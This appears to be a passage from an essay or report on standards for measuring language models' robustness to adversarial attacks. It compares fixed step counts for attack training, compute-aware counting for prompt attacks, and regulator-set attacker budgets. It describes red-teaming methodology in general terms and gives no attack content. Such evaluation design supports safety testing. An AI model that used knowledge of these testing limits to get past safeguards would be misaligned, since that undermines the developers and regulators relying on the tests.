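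A fixed step count is the easiest standard to repeat and compare between laboratories, provided that everyone uses the same data, batch size and search for training settings. But the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. With the batches that Glarou and Jaggi used, 500 steps would take about five minutes on their largest model and eight and a half hours on a model with 100 billion parameters. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* raises the same problem for prompt attacks, where the computation required can differ by orders of magnitude for the same number of queries. It proposes counting total operations instead. Developers can also train against a known limit.

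The budget standard comes closest to the decision a developer or regulator faces, which is whether to allow a certain kind of access to a certain model. But someone has to choose the attacker. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to assume an attacker with little money or skill, which could make its finding correct for that attacker but useless for deciding on release. Underwriters' ratings for safes avoid part of this problem because the manufacturer doesn't decide which tools the testers may use. A regulator could likewise set two or three budgets for each kind of access, each specifying the attacker's money, team, dataset and time, and require every developer to test against them.
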